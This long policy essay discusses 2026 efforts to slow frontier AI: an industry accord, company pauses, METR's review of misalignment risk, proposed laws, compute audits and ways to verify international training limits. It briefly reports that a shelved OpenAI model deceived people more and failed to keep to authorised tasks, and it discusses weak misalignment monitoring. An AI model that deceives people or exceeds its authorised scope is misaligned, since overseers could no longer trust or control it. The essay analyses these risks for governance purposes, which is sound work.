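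Connor Martin used to be deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can attach conditions to foreign investments that threaten national security. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin applies the same standard to the Accord and finds that the Accord leaves the work of meeting that standard to others.

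The Accord cannot be an effective way to slow development, because it does not mention slowing down. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, pointed out this omission, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. A company could build all four layers and still train its next model as fast as before. The layers might make that model safer, but the Accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", so each company can decide what those terms require.

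The outside auditor could verify some of the promises. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. If each company chooses its own auditor, two favourable reports may describe very different levels of safety. Monitoring is also limited because the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and no government body or competitor has a right to see the report.

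Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Martin notes that a government lawyer would strike out the words "believe" and "should", which introduce the four layers, because nobody can prove that a company has broken a pledge worded that way. But near the end of the Accord, the signatories wrote that their companies "are committed to doing this", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

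This second wording may matter because of consumer protection law. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies explains that the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, including a company's failure to keep a public promise. The Commission made Everalbum delete its models in 2021. But a company could argue that it had promised only "robust" controls and considered its own robust. The Commission would also have to learn of the failure, and could then decline to bring a case.

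Martin mainly criticises the Accord for leaving the companies' commercial incentives unchanged. Moving staff and computing power to safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as one spent on making models more capable. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, according to its leaked filing for a stock market listing, and had committed large sums to data centres. A company in that position has strong reasons to keep releasing better models.

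### Two companies slow down by themselves

Some companies held back without a binding agreement. After the July intrusion, OpenAI paused work on its next Astra model and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful results. In late September it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to tasks it was authorised to do.

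OpenAI gave up sales to keep a faulty model from the public, which is good evidence that internal standards can restrain a company. But shelving a release restricts deployment without stopping development, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Anthropic's restraint came closer to what Amodei had asked for. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Anthropic also began training sensitive models on isolated computer clusters to make their weights harder to steal, and paused the general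 release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

The six-week delay was probably a significant competitive setback. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that favours slowing down, estimated that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of the delay itself.

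The difference probably arose because Anthropic continued smaller research projects. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a "software overhang". If researchers keep finding better methods while a large training run is on hold, they can use all of those methods when it starts. The delayed model may then be better than the one they would have trained in November. Anthropic's competitors also kept developing models, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

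Amodei described Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Their cost suggests that the company is sincere, but competitors have no assurance that it will repeat them. Competitors would also have trouble confirming from outside the company that a training run had not started.

### What METR could and could not establish

The September essay named METR, a group that evaluates advanced models, as a suitable embedded evaluator. On 20 October METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

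METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This matters for pacing because a risk that is low only because abilities are limited will rise as they improve. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

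The review shows the value of access. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But access could not make weak tests stronger. An evaluator can check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, but neither the evaluator nor the company will find a danger that no existing test detects.

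Redactions also limited METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this progress and some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. Companies have legitimate secrets, but readers of the public report had to take important parts of the argument on trust.

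Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the findings meant that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR can announce such a judgement but cannot order the company to act on it.

### From a leaked bill to five principles

A law could attach consequences to an evaluator's findings. On 16 October Politico published the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill under discussion. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise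 enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) published stronger proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the details. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. States could impose stricter rules than the federal ones.

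These proposals cover much of what the Accord omits. Licensing testers would make it harder for a company to choose lenient ones, and a regulator with power over training could act on a bad result before anyone had built the model. The requirement to assess internal use would also cover unreleased models that may fall outside the EU AI Act. Amodei accepts that voluntary restraint is not enough, because one company that refuses could endanger everyone.

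Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier model, though it could use it for safety work in the meantime. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four such generations a year, however quickly AI could build them. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. A company might evade the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable", so regulators would have to measure the total change over a period.

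For the frontier as a whole, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute. A model that passed a threshold could not proceed unless its safety had improved to match. Thresholds could cope with more efficient training methods better than a fixed FLOP limit could, but the essay gives no values for them. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI has suggested tracking one possible measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A regulator could compare perplexity over time, but perplexity would not reflect abilities gained in later training.

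According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, expanded on this objection. He argues that Amodei's proposal to regulate only frontier developers, though it seems considerate towards small companies, favours firms with "armies of lawyers", which could write the rules and keep others from joining the frontier. He adds that Amodei's many ideas for controlling AI include none for controlling the officials who could switch it off.

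Legal costs are a weak objection for frontier companies, which can use 100,000 chips to train a single model. A speed limit is a better reason for suspicion, because it could preserve the lead of whichever companies were ahead when it began. Anthropic also drafted its own bill in private. A law that Congress wrote in public, with appeals and expiry dates for orders, would be easier to trust. The June suspension of two Anthropic models showed why companies might want those two protections.

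### Auditing how companies use their compute

A regulator could not enforce a waiting period without knowing what a company's computers were doing, because staff could run the forbidden model on machines that the evaluator never saw. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. A cap would then move compute away from research that makes AI more capable.

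The company would first log every job on its chips, including how many hours it took, the type of chip, who ran it, and details such as the model and data involved. Because chips differ in speed, the company would convert the hours into a common unit. If a new chip did the work of four H100s, for example, 1,000 hours on it would count as 4,000 H100-hours.

AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Capabilities research includes training more capable models, experimenting with better methods, preparing data, and running AI internally to help with any of these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research, since a company could otherwise relabel almost anything as safety. The cap would therefore also restrict some useful safety work. Larsen and Dean admit that the boundary is hard to define.

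Finally, the company would publish the totals. Larsen and Dean give this example of a company before and after the change:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder appears to be compute for customer requests that the company later uses in training. Larsen and Dean count this towards capabilities, which brings the totals to 66 per cent before and 20 per cent after.

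Of every 100 chips, the company would move 45 out of capabilities research. Most of these would go to serving customers, where they could earn money if there was enough demand. This partly answers Martin's point about incentives, because a company can slow down this way without leaving its chips unused. Safety research would get almost three times as much compute as before.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the plan, with a stricter cap of 15 per cent from January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid rise in ability as AI improves AI) by a year. They assume that such an explosion would otherwise happen, that companies would obey the cap from the start, and that a shortage of compute would slow research even when AI did much of the work. If better ideas could replace most experiments, the delay would be shorter.

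The growth of data centres also matters because the cap limits research to a share of a company's compute, not a fixed amount. In a hypothetical example, a company has 100 units of compute, uses 64 for capabilities research, and doubles its total every year. The cap would first reduce its research to 15 units, but would allow 30 after one year and 60 after two, almost as much as before the cap. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold research constant.

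A dishonest company could mislead the auditor by mislabelling jobs or hiding computers. It could also rent another company's model to do its research. In the supplements to their plan, Larsen and Dean conclude that the basic method could not withstand companies determined to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company with a 15 per cent cap could secretly use 21 per cent, or two-fifths more than it was allowed.

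Even so, audited disclosures would make several of the earlier promises easier to believe. Anthropic could show that it had delayed a training run and had not used the freed compute for other capabilities research. An evaluator could check a 60-day wait by looking for jobs that used the new model. The auditor would still need access to every data centre, and the law would have to penalise false figures.

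In August, the same group's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had compared other ways to slow American development. The group thought the simplest was a temporary ban on improving frontier models, under which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. Another was to let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that had finished training at least nine months earlier, which is three times Amodei's longest initial wait.

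Lifland and colleagues considered a limit on risk itself the best system in principle. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government might require that risk to stay below, for example, a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A constant risk of 1 per cent a month would amount to about 11 per cent over a year, which few people would call safe. METR's doubts about the available methods suggest that assessors would also struggle to tell a 1 per cent risk from a 2 per cent risk. Auditors can check whether a company complies with a compute cap, although the cap is a cruder rule.

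### The Institute for Progress's doubts

Some people who want the government to prepare are unsure that it should slow AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, accept the evidence that companies are moving towards fully automated AI research. They are less sure how much this will accelerate AI or whether it will cause severe risks, and they worry that badly designed regulation could do more harm than a slowdown would prevent.

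They therefore favour a conditional rule, which the institute's report calls "if-then" pacing. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were likely to be dangerous, and at what point. If a company passed that point, it would get incentives to move resources into safety or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This shift resembles the one Larsen and Dean propose, but it would happen only after evidence of danger.

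Fist and colleagues also set five criteria for measures that the government would be unlikely to regret:

- They should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up.
- They should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous.
- They should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
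- They should not create a regulator that others could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

Anthropic's voluntary delay does poorly on the fourth criterion because the company lost time while Google kept releasing models. An immediate compute cap for every frontier company would avoid that problem and give customers more compute, but it could be an expensive mistake if automated research proved harmless. Audited disclosure without a cap fits the criteria much better because it would cost relatively little and give the government better evidence for deciding whether to go further.

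Waiting for a threshold before acting may mean acting too late. METR's November findings suggest that the acceleration has already begun, and the public did not see all of the evidence. A conditional rule would need the audits, the power to act and the threshold itself in place before anyone crossed it.

### Getting a law through Congress

Voters seem ready for a slowdown. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. In the November 2026 elections, the Democrats won 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives.

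Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Wiblin thinks this is probably achievable, because several Republican senators have led efforts to regulate AI. But Trump opposes binding rules and can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects more success with narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports and better security for model weights, or with provisions attached to bills that Congress has to pass.

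Some legislators want much stricter limits on AI than Amodei does. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The bill would face the same veto.

Larsen and Dean would like their cap to start in January 2027, the month the new Congress takes office. The first companies to accept a cap would therefore have to do so voluntarily, and they would still need assurance that competition law allowed them to act together.

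### Losing ground to China

Amodei refuses to support a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. A slowdown only in the United States raises a similar worry. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American ones. If a slowdown delayed only American developers, and by a year, China would lead by about five or six months.

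If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because they benefit from following closely behind. They train on American models' answers, copy methods that have already worked and learn from published research. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 or 14 months behind, about twice the present gap. It concludes that restricting American companies' compute or methods would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

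ChinaTalk also points out that each gain in ability requires a multiple of the previous compute. If every doubling of research compute brings an equal gain, a company that cut its research compute from 64 units to 16 would give up only two of these gains. This is reassuring about China, but it also means a large cut might delay dangerous AI by less than its supporters hope.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), from the research group Forethought, makes a different argument: the United States could slow down for a while and still be able to move faster later. It has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and compute becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research, because additional chips can run additional AI researchers. Parrack considers several ways this could go wrong. China might combine its companies' compute while American companies continued to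 compete, the United States might misjudge its lead, or export controls might fail, a possibility that the smuggling figures make hard to dismiss.

How much these risks matter depends on how long the slowdown has to last. Amodei writes that with the right choices the dangers of AI can become "very small". Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. Amodei also says little about international agreements in the November essay. Lifland expects that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead over China. He would pause capabilities research as soon as possible, partly to convince the Chinese government that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, American companies would resume the research, but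 only as fast as they had to to stay ahead.

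## How rival states could check each other's AI training

In a joint slowdown, the American and Chinese governments would each need a way to check what the other country's developers were training. They could start with a more modest agreement to declare every training run above a set amount of compute. Both countries could go on building more powerful AI, but not in secret. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence and foreign policy, suggests that both governments might value the warning, because a surprise could force either of them into a costly emergency effort to catch up. The agreement is less attractive to a country that expects its lead to become permanent, since its declarations would help the other side respond.

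### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out a detailed plan for such checks, drawing on interviews with 18 specialists. The plan covers work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months and leaves smaller projects alone. Applied to an agreement on declarations, it would require inspectors to confirm three things:

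- Each declared run took place as described, and was as large as the developer reported.
- The known data centres did not carry out any other large runs.
- Nobody was operating a large collection of chips somewhere else.

Baker and colleagues include a fourth task, checking that declared models have the properties the rules require, such as passing a safety test. An agreement that only required declarations could mostly skip this task, so it would be easier to verify than a limit on what AI can do.

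A careful cheat would train wherever detection is least likely. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a secret run in a known data centre but only a 20 per cent chance in a hidden one, the cheat will use the hidden one, and better meters in the known data centres will not help. Baker and colleagues would therefore track random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. They accept that this is harder for chips already in use, and smuggled chips would be the hardest to trace.

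### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the methods into six layers. In principle, each layer could verify an agreement by itself if governments developed it fully.

| Layer | What it observes | How it could fail | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | Code and data on each chip | Flaws in the chip, or a dishonest supplier | Low; needs more secure chips |
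| 2. Network taps | Data passing between chips | Traffic that the taps miss or cannot read | Designs, with analysis unsolved |
| 3. Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signs | Readings with more than one explanation | Early tests, with analysis unsolved |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff choose to report | A small, loyal or frightened staff | Could start soon |
| 5. Interviews with staff | Admissions and inconsistent accounts | Convincing lies | Could start soon |
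| 6. National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacked systems | Good counter-intelligence | Already in use |

Chips with the right security features would give inspectors the clearest view, because each chip could sign a record of what it had computed. But AI chips are designed mainly for speed, and the security features they do have are not always reliable. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's features of this kind. Some hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

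Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because both governments could examine the design and take random samples apart. In June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposed a gateway that would tap a cluster's traffic and process it for later checking. The design is schematic, so engineers would still have to build it and try to break it. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all the traffic between individual chips would mean redesigning some of the most advanced equipment in a data centre.

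The three layers that rely on people need much less preparation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a secret run independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87 per cent, but if only 20 know, it is about 18 per cent. A secret project may need fewer people as AI does more of the research. A government could also intimidate a whole workforce at once, and a report would then be little more likely with 200 employees than with 20.

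Barnett and colleagues assess readiness similarly, rating whistleblowing and espionage as high and monitoring through features built into chips as low. Their high rating for monitoring at the data-centre level looks more optimistic than Baker and colleagues' view of external devices, probably because it includes simpler measures, such as limiting the connections between chips.

Several layers of checks are stronger than one if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it only 12.5 per cent of the time. If the same weakness defeats all three, they will still miss it half the time. Evading a technical layer also requires people, such as engineers to tamper with the equipment, and any of them might reveal the violation.

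### Telling training from inference

In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly process a batch of data, exchange results and adjust the weights in step, so their power use rises and falls together. Chips used for inference respond to customers' requests, which arrive at different times, so their power peaks coincide less. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training's large synchronised peaks left only about 3 per cent of power capacity spare, compared with about 21 per cent for inference.

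An inspector might be able to recognise a training run by metering a data centre's electricity. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data centre in which one large run shares a meter with many smaller ones, and compares it with the same data centre running inference in place of the large run. The smaller runs make detection harder because their power use also rises and falls at regular intervals, in the same range as the large run's.

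Sensors closer to the chip collect more detail. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), researchers recorded the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. In some recordings they hid periods of training inside work declared as serving customers, which is the kind of deception inspectors would have to detect. The recordings are public, so other researchers can test their own detection methods on them. However, they cover only one type of chip and don't show whether inspectors could monitor a data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

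Even a perfect detector of AI training would not be enough for this agreement, because it would not show which model a data centre was training or how much compute the run had used. The distinction between training and inference is also less clear when a model generates its own training data, as it often does in reinforcement learning, because much of that training consists of inference.

### Recomputing samples of a declared run

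To check that a declared run really happened, inspectors could repeat small parts of it:

1. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals during training and keeps the code and data.
2. After the developer has submitted these records, inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
3. On a separate cluster that both governments have secured, the inspectors load the weights from the start of an interval and repeat the training.
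4. They compare their result with the weights the developer saved at the end of the interval. Small differences are normal, because the same hardware can give slightly different results each time, but a large one suggests a false record.

If a developer has falsified 50 of the 1,000 intervals in a training run, inspectors who repeat 50 intervals at random have about a 92 per cent chance of choosing at least one false one. If only one interval is false, their chance is 5 per cent, so they would also need tests that take less computation and that they could apply to every interval.

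A successful match shows that the records are consistent, but a developer might have invented consistent records for a run that never took place. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring random starting weights and a random order for the training data, which would make forgery much harder. Researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences, and a random order does not work when the model generates its data as it learns.

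Recomputation also cannot reveal a run that the developer left out. For that, inspectors would compare the declared work with the time the chips were active:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak achieved)

The company in the earlier example, which ran 10,000 H100s for 90 days, might declare 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of their peak speed, the declared work would have taken 58 days. The other 32 days would have allowed another 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold. But if the chips achieved only 26 per cent of their peak, the declared work would have filled almost all of the 90 days. An honest but inefficient company could therefore seem to be cheating. Baker and colleagues propose assuming that companies use their chips efficiently and offering technical help to those that do not.

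Power meters could narrow down the possible explanations, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the inspector knows only the total power, while the operator decides how fast the chips run, what number formats they use and how much power goes to overheads. The meter also cannot confirm that the declared work took place. Inspectors would have to check that another way, such as by recomputing samples, so each method depends on the other.

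Small errors also matter more across a whole country. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China has the equivalent of about two million H100 chips. An error of 6 per cent, the figure Larsen and Dean gave for strong company audits, would leave 120,000 of them unaccounted for, more than in the largest training cluster Barnett describes. A cheating state would have to spread the hidden work thinly over many sites, which would slow the work and involve more people. But Baker and colleagues expect this kind of monitoring to work best in the early years of an agreement, before a small share of the world's chips is enough to do serious harm.

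### What else an inspector learns

Better measurement would not settle the matter, because inspectors who can confirm compliance may also learn secrets worth stealing or weaknesses worth attacking. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this has been the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might arm secretly and the other monitors it. The monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, the condition is

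[s + d(1 − s)] × B ≥ s × G − k

where s is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, d the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, B the benefit of the deal that the cheat would lose, G the gain from the new weapon and k the cost of building it. Success counts on the left side too, because the other state then learns of the weapon and ends the deal.

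If G is 100, B is 20, k is 2 and s is 10 per cent, the right side is 8, and the deal holds as long as monitoring detects at least a third of attempts. If faster technology raises s to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, monitoring has to detect about 88 per cent of them.

The second condition sets an upper limit on monitoring. If inspections reveal too much, the inspecting state may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. Suppose that happens once inspections detect 60 per cent of attempts. Any level between 33 and 60 per cent would then satisfy both states with the slower technology, but no level would satisfy both with the faster one.

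Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, even over a weapon that would give its owner a decisive advantage. With perfect monitoring, the honest side would learn of any cheating at once, so it would be no worse off than if it had never signed. On this view, AI's potential to give one side a decisive lead would not rule out an agreement, but it would make very thorough inspections necessary, and these are the most likely to expose secrets.

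Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors, because nobody could hide a battleship under construction. The same governments failed to limit armies and aircraft, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were.

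In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then decided it could not accept the same inspections of its own sites. The two sides settled on more limited inspections, and American engineers devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman chose which cases to study, so their evidence shows that the conflict between transparency and secrecy can block an agreement, but not how often this happens. However, the arms races they cover account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

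Unlike a battleship, a data centre can have both civilian and military uses, because the same chips may serve customers, train models and analyse intelligence. According to War on the Rocks, an inspector could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect some of the doubtful sites. According to Time, the Americans suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960 and the Soviets offered three. In late 1961 the Soviets withdrew their offer and complained that the West wanted to send "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand to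 seven, and the Soviets would consider only two or three.

Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, tried to close the gap. He pointed out in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. The United States could accept three inspections for the whole Soviet Union if it got two more for the Kurils alone. Wiesner thought this would deter secret tests about as well as five inspections usable anywhere.

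An AI agreement could apply this idea by allowing more inspections at commercial data centres than at sites that also do military work. But unlike earthquakes, which occur along faults, training runs can be moved, so a government could shift one to the sites with the fewest inspections.

The negotiators never agreed on a number, and the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, found that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Several countries still carried out more than 1,500 such tests over three decades, and governments agreed the text of a complete ban only in 1996. Better instruments had removed much of the original objection, but somebody still had to decide how much doubt was acceptable, and Richards and Zavales argue that governments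 had wrongly given this political question to technical experts.

### When better monitoring creates new problems

War on the Rocks argues that solving one problem in verifying AI can make another worse. Software that finds an undeclared training run in a country's chip records could also reveal how often its laboratories run experiments and how reliable its data centres are. The inspected government would then want to share less data, which would leave more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country could use that doubt to demand more inspections. Stored records add to the problem because a future AI system may extract secrets from them that nobody can find today.

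The proposed remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected government must also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a similar ideal, in which one country proves its compliance to another while both keep their most important secrets. According to War on the Rocks, nobody knows whether this is possible for AI training when a government is determined to defeat the monitoring.

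The missile sensor of the 1980s both improved monitoring and protected secrets, which suggests that the cycle is not inevitable. Checking AI training is harder, though, because developers keep changing how they train models, while a missile's size and shape are fixed.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues more confidently that inspectors could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide if they worked alongside a company's staff, questioned them and had access to its records. That is probably right if a government admits the inspectors. But this proposal would reveal more than any of the others, so rival governments are least likely to accept it.

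### What the agreement would have to define

The legal text would first have to define a single training run. A developer may train a model, improve it months later and combine it with the results of other runs, so the two governments would need the same rule for adding these together. The text would also have to list the chips it covers and specify who must submit a declaration, when, and what it must include.

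Each country would also need a national law requiring its laboratories, cloud providers and data centre operators to keep records that show any tampering. Other countries that host large numbers of chips would have to take part too, or a Chinese or American company could carry out undeclared training runs there.

The agreement would need to be just as precise about which sites inspectors may enter, how much notice they must give and what equipment they may install. It should also treat a refusal of access as a breach in itself. Otherwise a government hiding a violation could keep inspectors out, and the other side could only suspect it.

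### Who sees the data and who judges it

War on the Rocks describes a technical secretariat that two rival countries would run together. It would compare their declarations with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access when these did not match. A neutral organisation might seem less likely to steal secrets, but it would lack a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

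The secretariat's staff would not need to see a company's weights or code. In Baker and colleagues' plan, the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers that analyse the data, while the inspected side controls everything that leaves the building. The result could be as short as "pass" or "fail". Such a short result protects secrets but gives a government little evidence to show its allies or legislature when it accuses the other state of cheating.

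The choice of judges also matters because technical evidence can be slanted. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which was developing nuclear weapons, announced that instruments had detected an underground test only up to 250 miles (400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording from Alaska. Richards and Zavales note that this recording contained many other signals of similar size, so the revised figure was also doubtful.

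Even a good test of states' declarations about their AI training may flag more honest declarations than false ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors check 1,000 declarations a year and 10 are false. A test that catches 90 per cent of false declarations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones will flag 9 false declarations and about 50 honest ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged declarations will be false. If a second test is equally accurate but relies on unrelated evidence, about three-quarters of the declarations that both tests flag will be false.

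Baker and colleagues propose responding to doubtful evidence in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely and, if necessary, use more intrusive checks on a narrow part of the site. After that, they could demand a temporary pause of the suspected cluster or impose a partial penalty.

An agreement has to settle who decides when to move from one stage to the next. In 1958 the Western governments wanted an inspection after every unidentified seismic event, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. A veto would have let a cheating state block any investigation, but automatic inspections would have let false alarms repeatedly open secret sites to a rival. An AI agreement could make the early stages automatic and require a vote by the secretariat's governing body before inspectors entered a sensitive site or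 paused a cluster. If that body had only two members, however, either could block a majority, so the deciding votes would have to belong to other countries or to a panel that both had accepted in advance.

The stages would also need deadlines. American developers lead Chinese ones by six or seven months, and five stages of a month each would use up most of that lead. Pausing a cluster after the first alarm would save time but would usually stop honest work, so it would make more sense to wait until the cluster had failed a second, independent test.

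## A proposed international ban on training more powerful AI

An agreement that only required the United States and China to declare large training runs would leave both free to build more powerful AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would stop both countries, and eventually everyone else, from doing so. All four authors, including Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their draft has fifteen articles and would ban the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

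The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a model for that capability, the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever purpose they give. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the owner's purpose decides whether a chemical counts as a weapon.

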